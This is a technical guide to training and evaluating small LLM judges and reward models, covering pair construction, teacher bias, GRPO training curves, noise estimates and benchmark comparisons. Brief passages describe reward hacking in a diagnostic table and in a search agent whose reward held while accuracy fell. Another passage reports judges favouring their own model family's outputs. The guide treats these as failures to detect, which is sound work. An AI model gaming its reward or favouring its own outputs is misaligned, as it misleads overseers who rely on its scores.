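Extra labelling effort is therefore most useful on the test set. If three people label each example independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Labelling a 1,000-example test set this way takes 3,000 labels, which is affordable even when labelling the whole training set three times is not.

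### Constructing the pairs

The main danger in constructing pairs is that the judge may learn to pick the better response by something other than its quality. If a strong model writes all the good answers and a weak one writes all the bad ones, the judge can learn to recognise which model wrote each answer.

*RAGferee* avoids this by using 15 models, from 7B upwards, and sampling so that each one writes both good and bad answers. The remaining imbalance leaves little to exploit. The model with the largest imbalance, OLMo-2 32B, wrote the better answer in 41% of its appearances. *RAGferee* also balances the types of question. Simple questions fell from 66% of the source data to 25% of the final 5,000 pairs, and questions that require combining several facts rose from 1% to 8%.

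Length needs a similar check. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, a program that only counts words scores 70%. Discarding pairs until the longer answer wins half the time fixes this, but it would remove 4,000 of every 10,000 pairs. Rewriting answers in different styles keeps more of the data. RM-Bench has three versions of every good and bad answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs in which style and quality vary separately. The same method would work for training data.

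If a judge sees two responses together, the better one should come first in half of the training pairs. Li and colleagues balanced the positions within each source of their 48,000 critique-free pairs. Balancing only the combined dataset could leave a pattern within each topic, such as the better answer usually coming first in code but second in mathematics. Showing every pair in both orders also works, but it doubles the training compute without adding labels.

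Training and test data should be split by prompt, not by pair. Suppose each prompt has five pairs and a random 20% of all pairs go into the test set. A test pair's prompt then has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of also appearing in training, so the judge could do well by remembering which answers to that prompt were good. A stricter test holds out a whole source, as Ghari and colleagues did when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

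The last step is to remove training prompts that also appear in a public benchmark. Exact matching catches only direct copies, so it is safer to also remove any prompt that shares a long run of words with a benchmark question. Even without shared prompts, a judge has an advantage on a test built in the same way as its training data. In *EnGRICH*, two of the seven benchmarks (HelpSteer3 and LitBench) come from the same collections as some of the training pairs. This makes comparisons with other published judges less fair, but it doesn't affect comparisons between methods trained on the same data.

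Building the pairs can take much more computation than training. *RAGferee* used 496 GPU-hours to classify questions, generate answers and label them, or about six GPU-minutes per pair. Training each judge took 3 to 8 GPU-hours.

### What a judge inherits from its teacher

A small judge trained on labels from a stronger model, the teacher, also learns the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher agrees with experts on 85% of pairs and the judge agrees with the teacher on 90%. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the experts on 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. The judge can do better if the teacher's errors are random, since training averages them out, but it will copy a consistent preference for a certain tone or format.

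One such preference is for text from the teacher's own model family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models recognise and favour their own outputs, and that the effect depends on how familiar the text is as well as which family wrote it. A small judge could therefore pick up this bias from its teacher's labels or from its own base model, so changing the teacher might not remove it.

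DeShong and colleagues propose a way to detect this bias without expert labels. Suppose a Qwen judge rates a Qwen model's answers 0.3 points higher than a Granite model's. The Qwen answers could simply be better. But if a control judge from another family finds a gap of only 0.1, the remaining 0.2 suggests favouritism. They also checked for favour towards the model that wrote the training data, by testing whether the difference between judges changed as the models trained on more of that data.

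None of the five judges tested met the criterion for bias. The test used only 200 scenarios, all from a coaching tool for dental hygiene students, so it could have missed a small effect. The judges were only prompted, so the test does not show whether a fine-tuned judge inherits the bias from its teacher.

Using several teachers from different families, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, should dilute the preferences of each. *RAGferee* used only DeepSeek-V3, and two of the 15 models that wrote answers had trained on the outputs of another DeepSeek model. Coman and colleagues balanced how often each model's answers won, so it is impossible to tell from the final counts whether DeepSeek-V3 favoured those two models. They acknowledge the risk of relying on one labelling model and did not compare its labels with human judgments. People could label a few hundred of the same pairs to estimate the teacher's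 error rate, and comparing the errors across the models that wrote the answers would show whether the teacher favours its own family.

### What explanations add to bare labels

In a method published in November 2026, Ghari and colleagues took explanations from a teacher model and ratings from people. The teacher first divides the task into criteria, such as accuracy, coherence and coverage for summaries. For every training example, it then writes a short explanation and a score for each criterion. One LoRA adapter, the explainer, learns to write these explanations. A second adapter learns to predict the human rating from the response and its explanation.

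GRPO then refines the explainer. The reward increases with the probability that the rating adapter gives to the actual human rating, so the explainer learns to write explanations that help predict human ratings, even where those explanations differ from the teacher's.

The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The small judge has 9B parameters for the first three tasks and 4B for images.

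| Task | Teacher | Bare ratings | Copied explanations | Explanations refined with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.464 | 0.480 |
| Safety | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.709 |
| Book recommendations | 0.199 | 0.286 | 0.251 | 0.346 |
| Image quality | 0.257 | 0.199 | 0.287 | 0.315 |

Copied explanations helped a lot on summaries, where the test articles came from a different source than the training posts, and on images, which had only about 8,000 training examples. On the other two tasks they did slightly worse than bare ratings. Refined explanations did best on all four tasks and always beat the teacher, although on images the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. A judge trained on human ratings can therefore be more accurate than its teacher.

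Some of the gain may come from averaging, because the scores with explanations are means over eight sampled explanations, while the judge trained on bare ratings writes none. Sampling eight explanations also means the method takes a lot of compute to use as a reward. The refined method did much worse with a smaller model, reaching 0.436 on summaries with a 4B model but only 0.143 with a 2B one.

The reasoning bonus in *EnGRICH* (October 2026) depends on lists of points that a critique should cover. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs have a critique written by a person, and a separate language model turns each of these critiques into a list. A LoRA adapter then learns to write such lists from the prompt and the two responses alone, so it can produce them for the other 48,000 pairs.

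The lists also help when all of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. The judge is then shown which points one of its critiques missed, but not the correct verdict, and revises that critique. If the new verdict is correct, it replaces the old one, so the group contains both correct and incorrect verdicts for GRPO to learn from.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | Gemma 3 12B, average of seven benchmarks |
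|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Supervised, imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with bare labels | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Simply imitating the critiques made the 4B judge worse, though this method used only the 12,000 pairs that had them. Li and colleagues also kept all 60,000 labels and compared using 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, and even a small number helped.

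Most of the benefit seems to come from extending the critiques to other pairs. When the team used the lists only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs, the 12B judge averaged 67.4%, no better than GRPO with labels alone.

The critiques also made the judge's reasoning more reliable. The team used GPT-5.5 to compare the 12B judge's arguments with those of human critics. With the bonus, 17% of the judge's correct verdicts rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 26% without it.

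## Reading the training curves

A falling training loss is weak evidence that a judge is improving, because an adapter can memorise the training labels. The more useful curves come from held-out examples: the loss, the share of pairs the judge ranks correctly, the margin between the two scores in a pair, and the share of outputs that a program cannot parse.

A loss value means little unless you know where it started and how low it should go. A scalar reward model starts near 0.69, the loss for guessing. If 10% of its labels are wrong at random, a model that learns the task without memorising the errors levels off at about 0.33. A training loss well below that suggests it is memorising them. For single-digit ratings with a bell-curve target of width 1, guessing gives a loss of 2.30, and even a perfect judge gets about 1.4 because the target spreads probability over several digits.

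When a model learns to write text, the training loss usually drops steeply and then levels off. The model card for *qwen3.6 27b lora 1000ex da250 t1t3 numina750*, an adapter trained on about 1,000 examples, lists a loss of 1.59 at step 5, 0.86 at step 10, and values between 0.69 and 0.77 from step 15 to step 30. The small changes after step 15 are ordinary noise, since each step averages the loss over only 16 examples.

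Loss can also keep falling when predictions barely improve. For a related adapter, *qwen3.6 27b lora 500k da20 t1t3 ep2*, a second pass through the data lowered the training loss from 0.952 to 0.810, but the share of correctly predicted tokens rose only from 77.5% to 77.8%. If the two losses are averages over each pass, part of the fall may be an artefact, because the first average includes the high values at the start of training.

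Held-out loss can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a judge ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly and always favours its choice by a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 and gives a loss of 0.50. If more training doubles every margin, the rankings stay the same but the loss rises to 0.62. Tripling the margins raises it to 0.85, which is higher than the 0.69 the judge would get by giving both responses in every pair a probability of 0.5.

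A judge whose held-out loss rises while its accuracy holds steady has become overconfident. It is still as good a reward for GRPO as before, because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the change in scale. Overconfidence does matter if the score has to pass a fixed cutoff or is added to other rewards. To check for it, one can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and see whether the judge is right about 90% of the time when it predicts 0.9. Dividing all the scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs usually corrects most of the overconfidence.

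A judge that writes out its reasoning also needs a curve for malformed and unfinished outputs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), most ratings by Qwen3.8-27B hit a 1,024-token limit partway through the reasoning, while almost none by a Gemma model did. The team reran Qwen with a 4,096-token limit. Dropping the unfinished ratings could have biased the results, since the examples that need the most reasoning are probably the hardest.

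### Diagnosing a judge's training run

| Problem | Training loss | Held-out ranking accuracy | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Still falling at the end | Still rising | Train for more epochs |
| Overfitting | Keeps falling | Peaks, then drops | Test an earlier checkpoint |
| Learning rate too high | Jumps around, or levels off early at a high value | Low, and very different between seeds | Repeat at a third of the rate |
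| Adapter too small | Matches a larger adapter's curve at first, then falls more slowly | Lower than the larger adapter's | Repeat at four times the rank |

Underfitting and a lack of adapter capacity look alike in a single run, because the loss is still falling slowly in both cases. Underfitting is much more likely with a few thousand ratings or preference labels, which fill little of an adapter's capacity.

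If the held-out scores are identical at every checkpoint, the evaluation is probably not using the adapter. *Grokking in multi probe DPO* describes such a case with a Qwen3.6 model. The saved adapter's weights had slightly different names from the ones the loading code expected, and the code skipped them without an error. Comparing a few outputs with the adapter on and off would have revealed this.

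### A judge trained on a few hundred expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is a useful example because its first runs stopped too early. Its ratings come from the dataset described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which was built from short argumentative texts and critiques of them. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, which took 5 to 15 minutes for short texts. At that pace, rating the 343 training critiques in one of the judge's data splits would take about 29 to 86 hours.

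The main measure is a weighted ranking error, computed from pairs of critiques of the same text. A pair's error is zero if the judge orders the critiques as the expert did, the difference between the expert's ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. For example, reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.3 gives an error of 0.6. The measure averages these errors over the pairs for each text, then over texts. Random scores give an error of 0.173.

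Cooper and colleagues prefer this to squared error, which rewards cautious ratings. For example, if every expert rating were 0 or 1, a judge that picked the correct side 80% of the time would have a mean squared error of 0.20 by answering 0 or 1, but 0.16 by answering 0.2 or 0.8. Only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than always guessing the dataset's average rating.

The team trained the judge, a rank-16 adapter on Qwen 3.6-27B, for three epochs on each of five train-test splits. Held-out error fell on all five splits. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team then trained longer on split 4.

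| Split 4 | Untrained | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training critiques | None | 343 | 262 |
| Fit to the training ratings | Not reported | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Held-out ranking error, English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Held-out ranking error, Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The fit is probably R², the share of the variation in the expert's ratings that the judge's ratings account for. The three-epoch judge had a fit of 0.20, so it was clearly underfitted. It had enough capacity to fit the ratings, since 343 single-digit ratings contain at most about 1,100 bits. The longer run had fewer critiques because the team set aside a quarter of the training texts for validation.

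The judge must have memorised some of the noise in the ratings to reach a fit of 0.98. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) estimates that an ideal rater would score only about 85 out of 100 on this dataset because experts disagree. The held-out error still kept falling, so memorising the training ratings did not stop the judge from improving on new texts. These figures don't show whether 12 epochs is the best training length, and the lowest error could have come at 8 epochs or at 20.

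A single split can show that longer training helped on one set of texts in one run, but not how much it would help on average. In tests of other models on 255 texts, Cooper and colleagues found 95% intervals of roughly ±0.016 to ±0.026, and one split probably has fewer texts. The improvement from 3 to 12 epochs was 0.023, about the same size as those margins. Comparing the two judges text by text would give a narrower interval, but the team did not report that interval. The fall of 0.057 from the untrained model is much harder to explain by chance. The Mandarin results agree but add little independent evidence, because they come from translations of the same critiques.

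Repeating the longer run on the other four splits would take little compute. If each example has about 2,000 tokens, twelve epochs on 262 critiques would take about an hour on one H100. The 27B model needs 54 GB in 16-bit precision, so ordinary LoRA fits on that GPU. QLoRA may not work, because the usual 4-bit library does not reliably support this model's layers, according to the first model card above.

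Most of the gain came from giving lower scores to bad critiques that the untrained model had overrated. Among the critiques in one test split that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. The trained judge scored none of them that high. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak in their dataset, so the judge could have learned to mark down their style. The improvement persisted when the team reworded the critiques, so the judge had not simply memorised phrases, although it could still rely on cues that survive rewording. On Mandarin translations, the three-epoch judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits.

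### The policy's curves

Loss is even less informative when a policy trains with GRPO. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the reported loss stays near zero whether or not the policy is learning. In a 32B run that Verma describes, the loss was exactly zero on 70% of steps because the rewards in every group were tied, but the model still learned from the remaining steps. *Learning to Present* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to make slides, recommends watching the reward and the share of completed tasks instead of the loss. Von Csefalvay, in *The post-training instrument cluster*, also warns against reading the GRPO loss like an ordinary one.

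The reward curve's shape depends on how the reward is scaled. In *GRPO Judge Experiments*, kalomaze trained judges to tell a real text from a copy that another model had subtly corrupted. The reward for each correct verdict grew with the fourth power of the batch's accuracy. If the reward for a correct verdict is exactly that power, the mean reward rises more than fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.17, when accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. This scaling factor is common to the whole batch and cancels within each group, so on its own it doesn't change the training. A separate accuracy curve shows the judge's improvement without the scaling.

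The spread of rewards within groups shows how much the policy has to learn from. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* calls it reward_std, and the training library Swift also logs the share of groups with no spread. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a share that stays above 0.5 suggests the prompts are too easy or too hard, and the average spread usually starts falling before this share jumps. That guide covers image models, but the calculation is the same.

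The share of tied groups is less useful when a judge gives fractional scores, because exact ties are rare. GRPO amplifies even tiny differences, so the spread of scores within each group should be compared with the judge's noise. If the judge samples its reasoning, scoring the same output several times measures that noise. If repeated scoring always gives the same result, rewording the output and scoring it again gives a rough estimate.

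Tied groups can also do harm because the penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies when the reward signal is zero. *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, a UCLA thesis, trained a 1.5B model to multiply numbers, using LoRA and GRPO on one A100. The first run became unstable partway through. Switching off the penalty for tied groups was one of two changes that substantially improved the results.

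Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A 99% to 1% split between two tokens gives an entropy of about 0.05. Verma treats a drop from 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of collapse, in which the policy writes nearly the same output every time, and suggests a warning threshold of 0.10.

These thresholds don't transfer well between tasks. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), entropy in the best run of a 7B tool-using model started at 0.079, below that warning line, and fell to 0.037 while the reward improved. In *ReCo* (2026), a 1.5B model ended at 0.041 with plain GRPO and at 0.164 with a variant that preserved more varied answers. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that a run has failed, but it is a reason to look at the outputs and the held-out score.

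KL divergence measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It can miss a loss of variety, since the two runs in *ReCo* had KL values on a similar scale. Brief spikes are not necessarily a problem. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), KL spiked occasionally but did not keep growing, and the policy earned higher rewards than with plain GRPO. Steady growth is more worrying when the held-out score is falling. Swift logs KL only when the drift penalty is on, so a run without the penalty needs a separate measurement. *Learning to Present* left the penalty out, and its policy collapsed when the team extended training to 1,000 steps.

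Output length needs its own curve because both the judge and the way the loss averages over tokens can favour longer answers. If length rises while quality stays flat, comparing length with judge score within each group shows whether the judge is causing the increase.

None of these curves measures quality directly, so a run also needs a periodic score from the gold evaluator on a fixed set of held-out prompts. At the HealthBench price given earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 would grade 200 answers for about $27. A run needs this independent score even when programs compute the reward. The mean reward of Verma's search agent held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the reward also counted qualities that were easier to improve than correctness.

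### From symptom to first check

Most of these rows come from Verma's catalogue of failures on one or a few GPUs, which covers rewards computed by programs. The rows on small judges and format bonuses draw on kalomaze's experiments.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is zero from the start | Task too hard, or the program cannot find the answer | Read 20 outputs and score them by hand |
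| Reward never moves, with no error message | The sampling engine is still using old weights | Compare its token probabilities with the trainer's |
| Small judge improves very slowly | Base model too weak; 3B learned much more slowly than 7B | Repeat a short run with a 7B model |
| Format is perfect but verdicts are no better than chance | The format bonus also rewards wrong verdicts | Give the bonus only for correct verdicts |
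| Mean reward is steady but the spread falls to zero | Outputs in each group all succeed or all fail | Plot the success rate for each prompt |
| Entropy falls and outputs become identical | The policy has stopped exploring | Check the held-out score, then the clip range and learning rate |
| Training is stable for about 80 steps, then collapses | Learning rate still at its peak while entropy falls | Plot both on the same chart |
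| Reward and KL rise while the gold score falls | Reward hacking | Read the highest-scoring outputs |
| Format errors appear only in evaluation | Training and evaluation format the prompt differently | Compare the two full prompts |

kalomaze found that a constant learning rate after a short warm-up worked better than a decaying one, but Verma had a run collapse at a constant rate and fixed it with a decaying one. Both could be right, since decay can end learning while the reward is still rising, but a constant rate keeps making large changes to a policy that has little variety left. It seems reasonable to start with a constant rate and lower it if entropy and the held-out score both start falling.

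### How much of a change is noise

If a judge is right on a fraction p of n independent test items, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The last column below shows how much picking the best checkpoint inflates its score. It gives the average amount by which the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints exceeds 80%, assuming that each has a true accuracy of 80% and that their errors on the test set are independent.

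| Test items | 95% interval at 50% accuracy | 95% interval at 80% accuracy | Inflation from picking the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±14.3 points | About 11 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.8 points | 1.4 points |

The formula is rough for 30 items. For 24 correct answers out of 30, the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 63% to 90%.

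Verma chose a search-agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. On two sets of 500 questions, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Two later summaries of 500-question evaluations reported overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1% for the same checkpoint, and Verma could not explain the difference. A confidence interval around a score accounts only for the choice of test questions, not for changes in the prompt, the decoding settings or the program that extracts the answers.

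The formula also assumes that the items are independent. *JSL-9B-judge*, a medical judge, was tested on 12,290 verdicts, but these came from 1,547 examples with about eight criteria each. At 90% accuracy, the interval would be ±0.5 points if every verdict were independent and ±1.5 points if all the verdicts on an example were right or wrong together. The true interval is in between. Resampling whole examples instead of single verdicts gives a fair estimate.

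Comparing two judges on the same items takes less data than comparing them on different ones. Suppose both judges score the same 500 pairs, and only judge A is right on 40 of them and only judge B on 20. A then leads by 4 points, with an interval of ±3.0 points. If the two judges had scored 84% and 80% on separate sets of 500 pairs, the interval would be ±4.8 points, and the same difference could easily be chance.

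Training again with a different random seed adds another source of variation, because the order of the data, the adapter's starting values and any sampled outputs all change. A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation, and more seeds don't reduce the error from a small test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two settings, each setting needs about

2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

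seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With Verma's figure of 5 points for σ, a 5-point difference needs 16 seeds per setting, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference 98. That is out of reach for most policy runs. Judges are cheaper. If a judge's accuracy varies by 1 point between seeds, about four seeds per setting can detect a 2-point difference, at around $10 each for an 8B judge.

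An estimate of σ from a few runs is unreliable. Using four seeds for each model, Verma found a standard deviation of 2.9 points for an NF4 model and 8.5 for a 16-bit one, and concluded that NF4 needs far fewer seeds. But if the true standard deviations were equal, a ratio that large would still occur in about one comparison out of nine.

Real checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so picking the best one inflates its score by less than the table shows. The inflation still grows with the number of checkpoints, learning rates and seeds tried. Choosing on a validation set and using the test set only once avoids this. With only a few hundred ratings, a validation set takes a large share of the training data (81 of 343 critiques for the conceptual reasoning judge), but without one there is no way to choose the number of epochs without inflating the test score.

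### Stopping rules

The measure of success has to be fixed before the run, because different measures can favour different checkpoints. Verma compared several ways to stabilise a mixture-of-experts model. One had the highest held-out accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps, so either could have been called the best if the measure had been chosen afterwards.

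For a judge, a simple rule is to measure ranking accuracy on the validation set after every epoch, stop after three epochs without improvement, and cap the run at, say, 15 epochs. Among checkpoints whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best, the earliest is a sensible choice because it has had the least time to memorise the training labels.

For a policy, Verma recommends stopping on combinations of signals:

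- If entropy is low but rewards still vary and the held-out score is rising, save a checkpoint and continue.
- If entropy is low, rewards no longer vary and the held-out score is flat or falling, stop.
- If KL jumps and the held-out score falls, stop or return to an earlier checkpoint.
- If the loss becomes infinite or undefined, stop immediately.

In Verma's runs, the training curves lagged behind real changes in ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps mean very little. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of six independent evaluations has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Requiring two declines in a row reduces this risk but delays detection by one evaluation interval.

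Before a checkpoint replaces the current model, Verma requires it to beat the base model by more than the noise on at least 500 held-out items, with both scored by the same evaluation script. Its KL must also be within the range of earlier stable runs, and at most about 5% of its outputs can have format errors. A new judge should pass a similar test against the old one, on the same items and in the number format it will run in.

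## How well small judges agree with stronger evaluators

A new judge may outperform the old one and still disagree with experts on a third of the answers it grades. How much that matters depends on what the judge is used for, so there are several ways to measure agreement.

### Four measures of agreement

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs on which the judge and the gold evaluator prefer the same response. A judge can get a respectable accuracy just by guessing, so *chance-corrected* measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract what guessing would achieve:

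κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Chance here is how often they would agree if each gave out its labels at random, in the proportions it actually uses. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge gave the same answer to every item in a hallucination test. That answer was correct for 58.1% of the items, but the judge's kappa is zero because it never varied its answer.

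*Rank correlation* compares whole systems instead of single answers. The judge's average score for each system gives a ranking, and Spearman's coefficient measures how closely that ranking matches the gold evaluator's. *Calibration* is whether the judge's probabilities match how often it is right. The previous section explained how to check this.

A judge can rank systems well while making many mistakes on individual answers. Suppose ten systems each answer 5,000 questions, and their true pass rates run from 40% to 85% in steps of five percentage points. A judge that gets a random quarter of its pass/fail verdicts wrong will report rates from about 45% to 67.5%. The reported rates are closer together than the true rates, but the random errors mostly cancel out over 5,000 answers, so the judge ranks all ten systems correctly about 98% of the time.

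A judge can also be right on most answers and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose the true pass rates run from 70% to 79%, and the weaker systems write longer answers. A second judge's only mistake is to pass some wrong answers because they are long. It wrongly passes none of the best system's answers, 2% of the next system's, and so on up to 18% of the worst system's. This judge is right on 91% of answers, but it reports 79% for the best system and 88% for the worst, and its ranking is exactly backwards.

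Real reward models show a milder version of this. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), a 27B model agreed with human preferences on 58.4% of English pairs, compared with 63.4% for a 7B model. But the 27B model ranked systems better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.84.

### What the public benchmarks test

The original *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,984 pairs of responses covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pairs with sets of four responses, usually one good and three bad, so random guessing scores about 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Its six categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

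The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and by a wider margin than the spread among the right answers. This matters for GRPO, which amplifies small differences in score.

Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Part of the drop comes from the format, which has the judge pick the best of four responses instead of two. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs would rank the good response above all three bad ones only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. CLM scored 35.1% with four responses and 59.3% when the same data was converted to pairs.

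RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices a small but decisive error when the style of the answers varies, while JudgeBench tests whether it can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. To build JudgeBench, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that drew both right and wrong responses. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. With so few pairs, a score of 80% is uncertain by about ±4 points.

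JudgeBench requires the right verdict in both orders of the two responses, so a judge that always picks the first response would score 0%, compared with 50% on an ordinary balanced test. Scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

### Small judges beside frontier models

The most recent small judges in the table below come from *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The most recent frontier scores come from *Reliability without Validity* (2026), published in June, and stronger frontier models have appeared since.

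| Judge | Scores published | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff 4B | November 2026 | 84.8% | – | 74.1% | – |
| RightDiff 8B | November 2026 | 86.1% | – | 76.1% | – |
| J4R 7B | 2025 | – | – | – | 56.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 2025 | – | 75.5% | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | – | 78.4% | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | – | 84.1% | – | – |
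| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | – | 76.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 and June 2026 | 93.2% | 79.5% | – | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | 94.3% | – | – | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 95.6% | – | – | 96.4% |

The two frontier scores above 95% on JudgeBench are probably slightly too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa there was 0.84, which would correspond to 92% accuracy on balanced pairs, so the percentages may exclude ties or contradictory verdicts.

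How small judges compare with stronger evaluators depends on the task. On RewardBench 2, the best 8B model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points overall. It scored higher on staying on topic (98.4% to 80.5%) and safety (96.7% to 88.1%), but lower on mathematics (77.6% to 89.8%). Small judges trail by much more on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

Tools can help small judges check responses. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B judge to write and run code before giving a verdict. The judge reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score on RewardBench 2.

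An average can also hide a loss in one area. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B judge on mathematics. Its accuracy in RewardBench's mathematics category rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but its safety accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

Chen and colleagues state that RightDiff surpasses all open reward models and leading proprietary judges. But the proprietary judges in their comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the open models do not include Skywork-Reward-V2.

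### The claim of 96.2% on RewardBench

Agnihotri and Pandey (2025) report in *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges* that a frozen 7B model with a rank-16 adapter and a one-line rubric scored 96.2% on RewardBench, higher than specialised reward models of 27B to 70B. If the result held more widely, a judge that costs about $10 to train could replace much larger ones.

The score would put the 7B judge slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out later and scored 95.6%. In the November 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, judges of 4B to 8B scored between 78.3% and 90.4%. Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that an 8B model can be an excellent judge, but its training data contained 26 million pairs, and reaching that level with a small adapter would be much more surprising.

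One possible explanation is that the training data overlaps with the benchmark. RewardBench reuses pairs from earlier datasets, including Anthropic's human preference data. Agnihotri and Pandey drew 10,000 pairs from the same Anthropic data to study the judge's explanations. This does not show that the judge trained on test pairs, but anyone relying on the score should first compare the training data with the benchmark.

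Even without overlap, a high score on the original RewardBench is weak evidence of general ability. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other teams' models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

The work also reports that a 7B policy trained with the judge solved 92% of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.8% for a 70B baseline. That baseline seems weak, since the 7B model in *QeRL* beat it before any training and came close to 92% after training on answers scored by a program. So the result doesn't show that the judge adds much where a program can check the answer.

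The 96.2% score comes from one nearly saturated test, so it doesn't show that small adapters match large reward models in general. The most useful replication would run the same adapter on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

### How long a fine-tuned judge stays accurate

Fine-tuning often helps much more on data similar to the training set than on other data. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tuning raised accuracy from 62.3% to 76.4% on held-out examples from the training distribution. On public benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 6.0.

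Singh, Xu and colleagues studied how well judges handle new models and new questions in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026). They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from weak models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and strong models, which solved 42–50%. They paired right answers with wrong answers from the same model.

They then trained three judges on 70,000 examples from either the weak or the strong group. The judges learned from GPT-4o's judgments by imitating the correct ones, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour correct judgments over incorrect ones, or by both. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to be right in both orders.

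The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two result columns and the last one use questions that were not in the training data. The two "new questions" columns compare accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions from the training data, using new answers in both cases.

| Judge and training | Weak-trained, moving to strong answers | Strong-trained, moving to weak answers | Weak-trained, new questions | Strong-trained, new questions | Gain on strong answers from training on them |
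|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | −4.1 | +1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | −5.5 | −1.3 | −4.5 | −2.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | −3.2 | −1.7 | −4.9 | −5.9 | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B, imitation | −4.0 | −1.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −5.5 | +4.3 |
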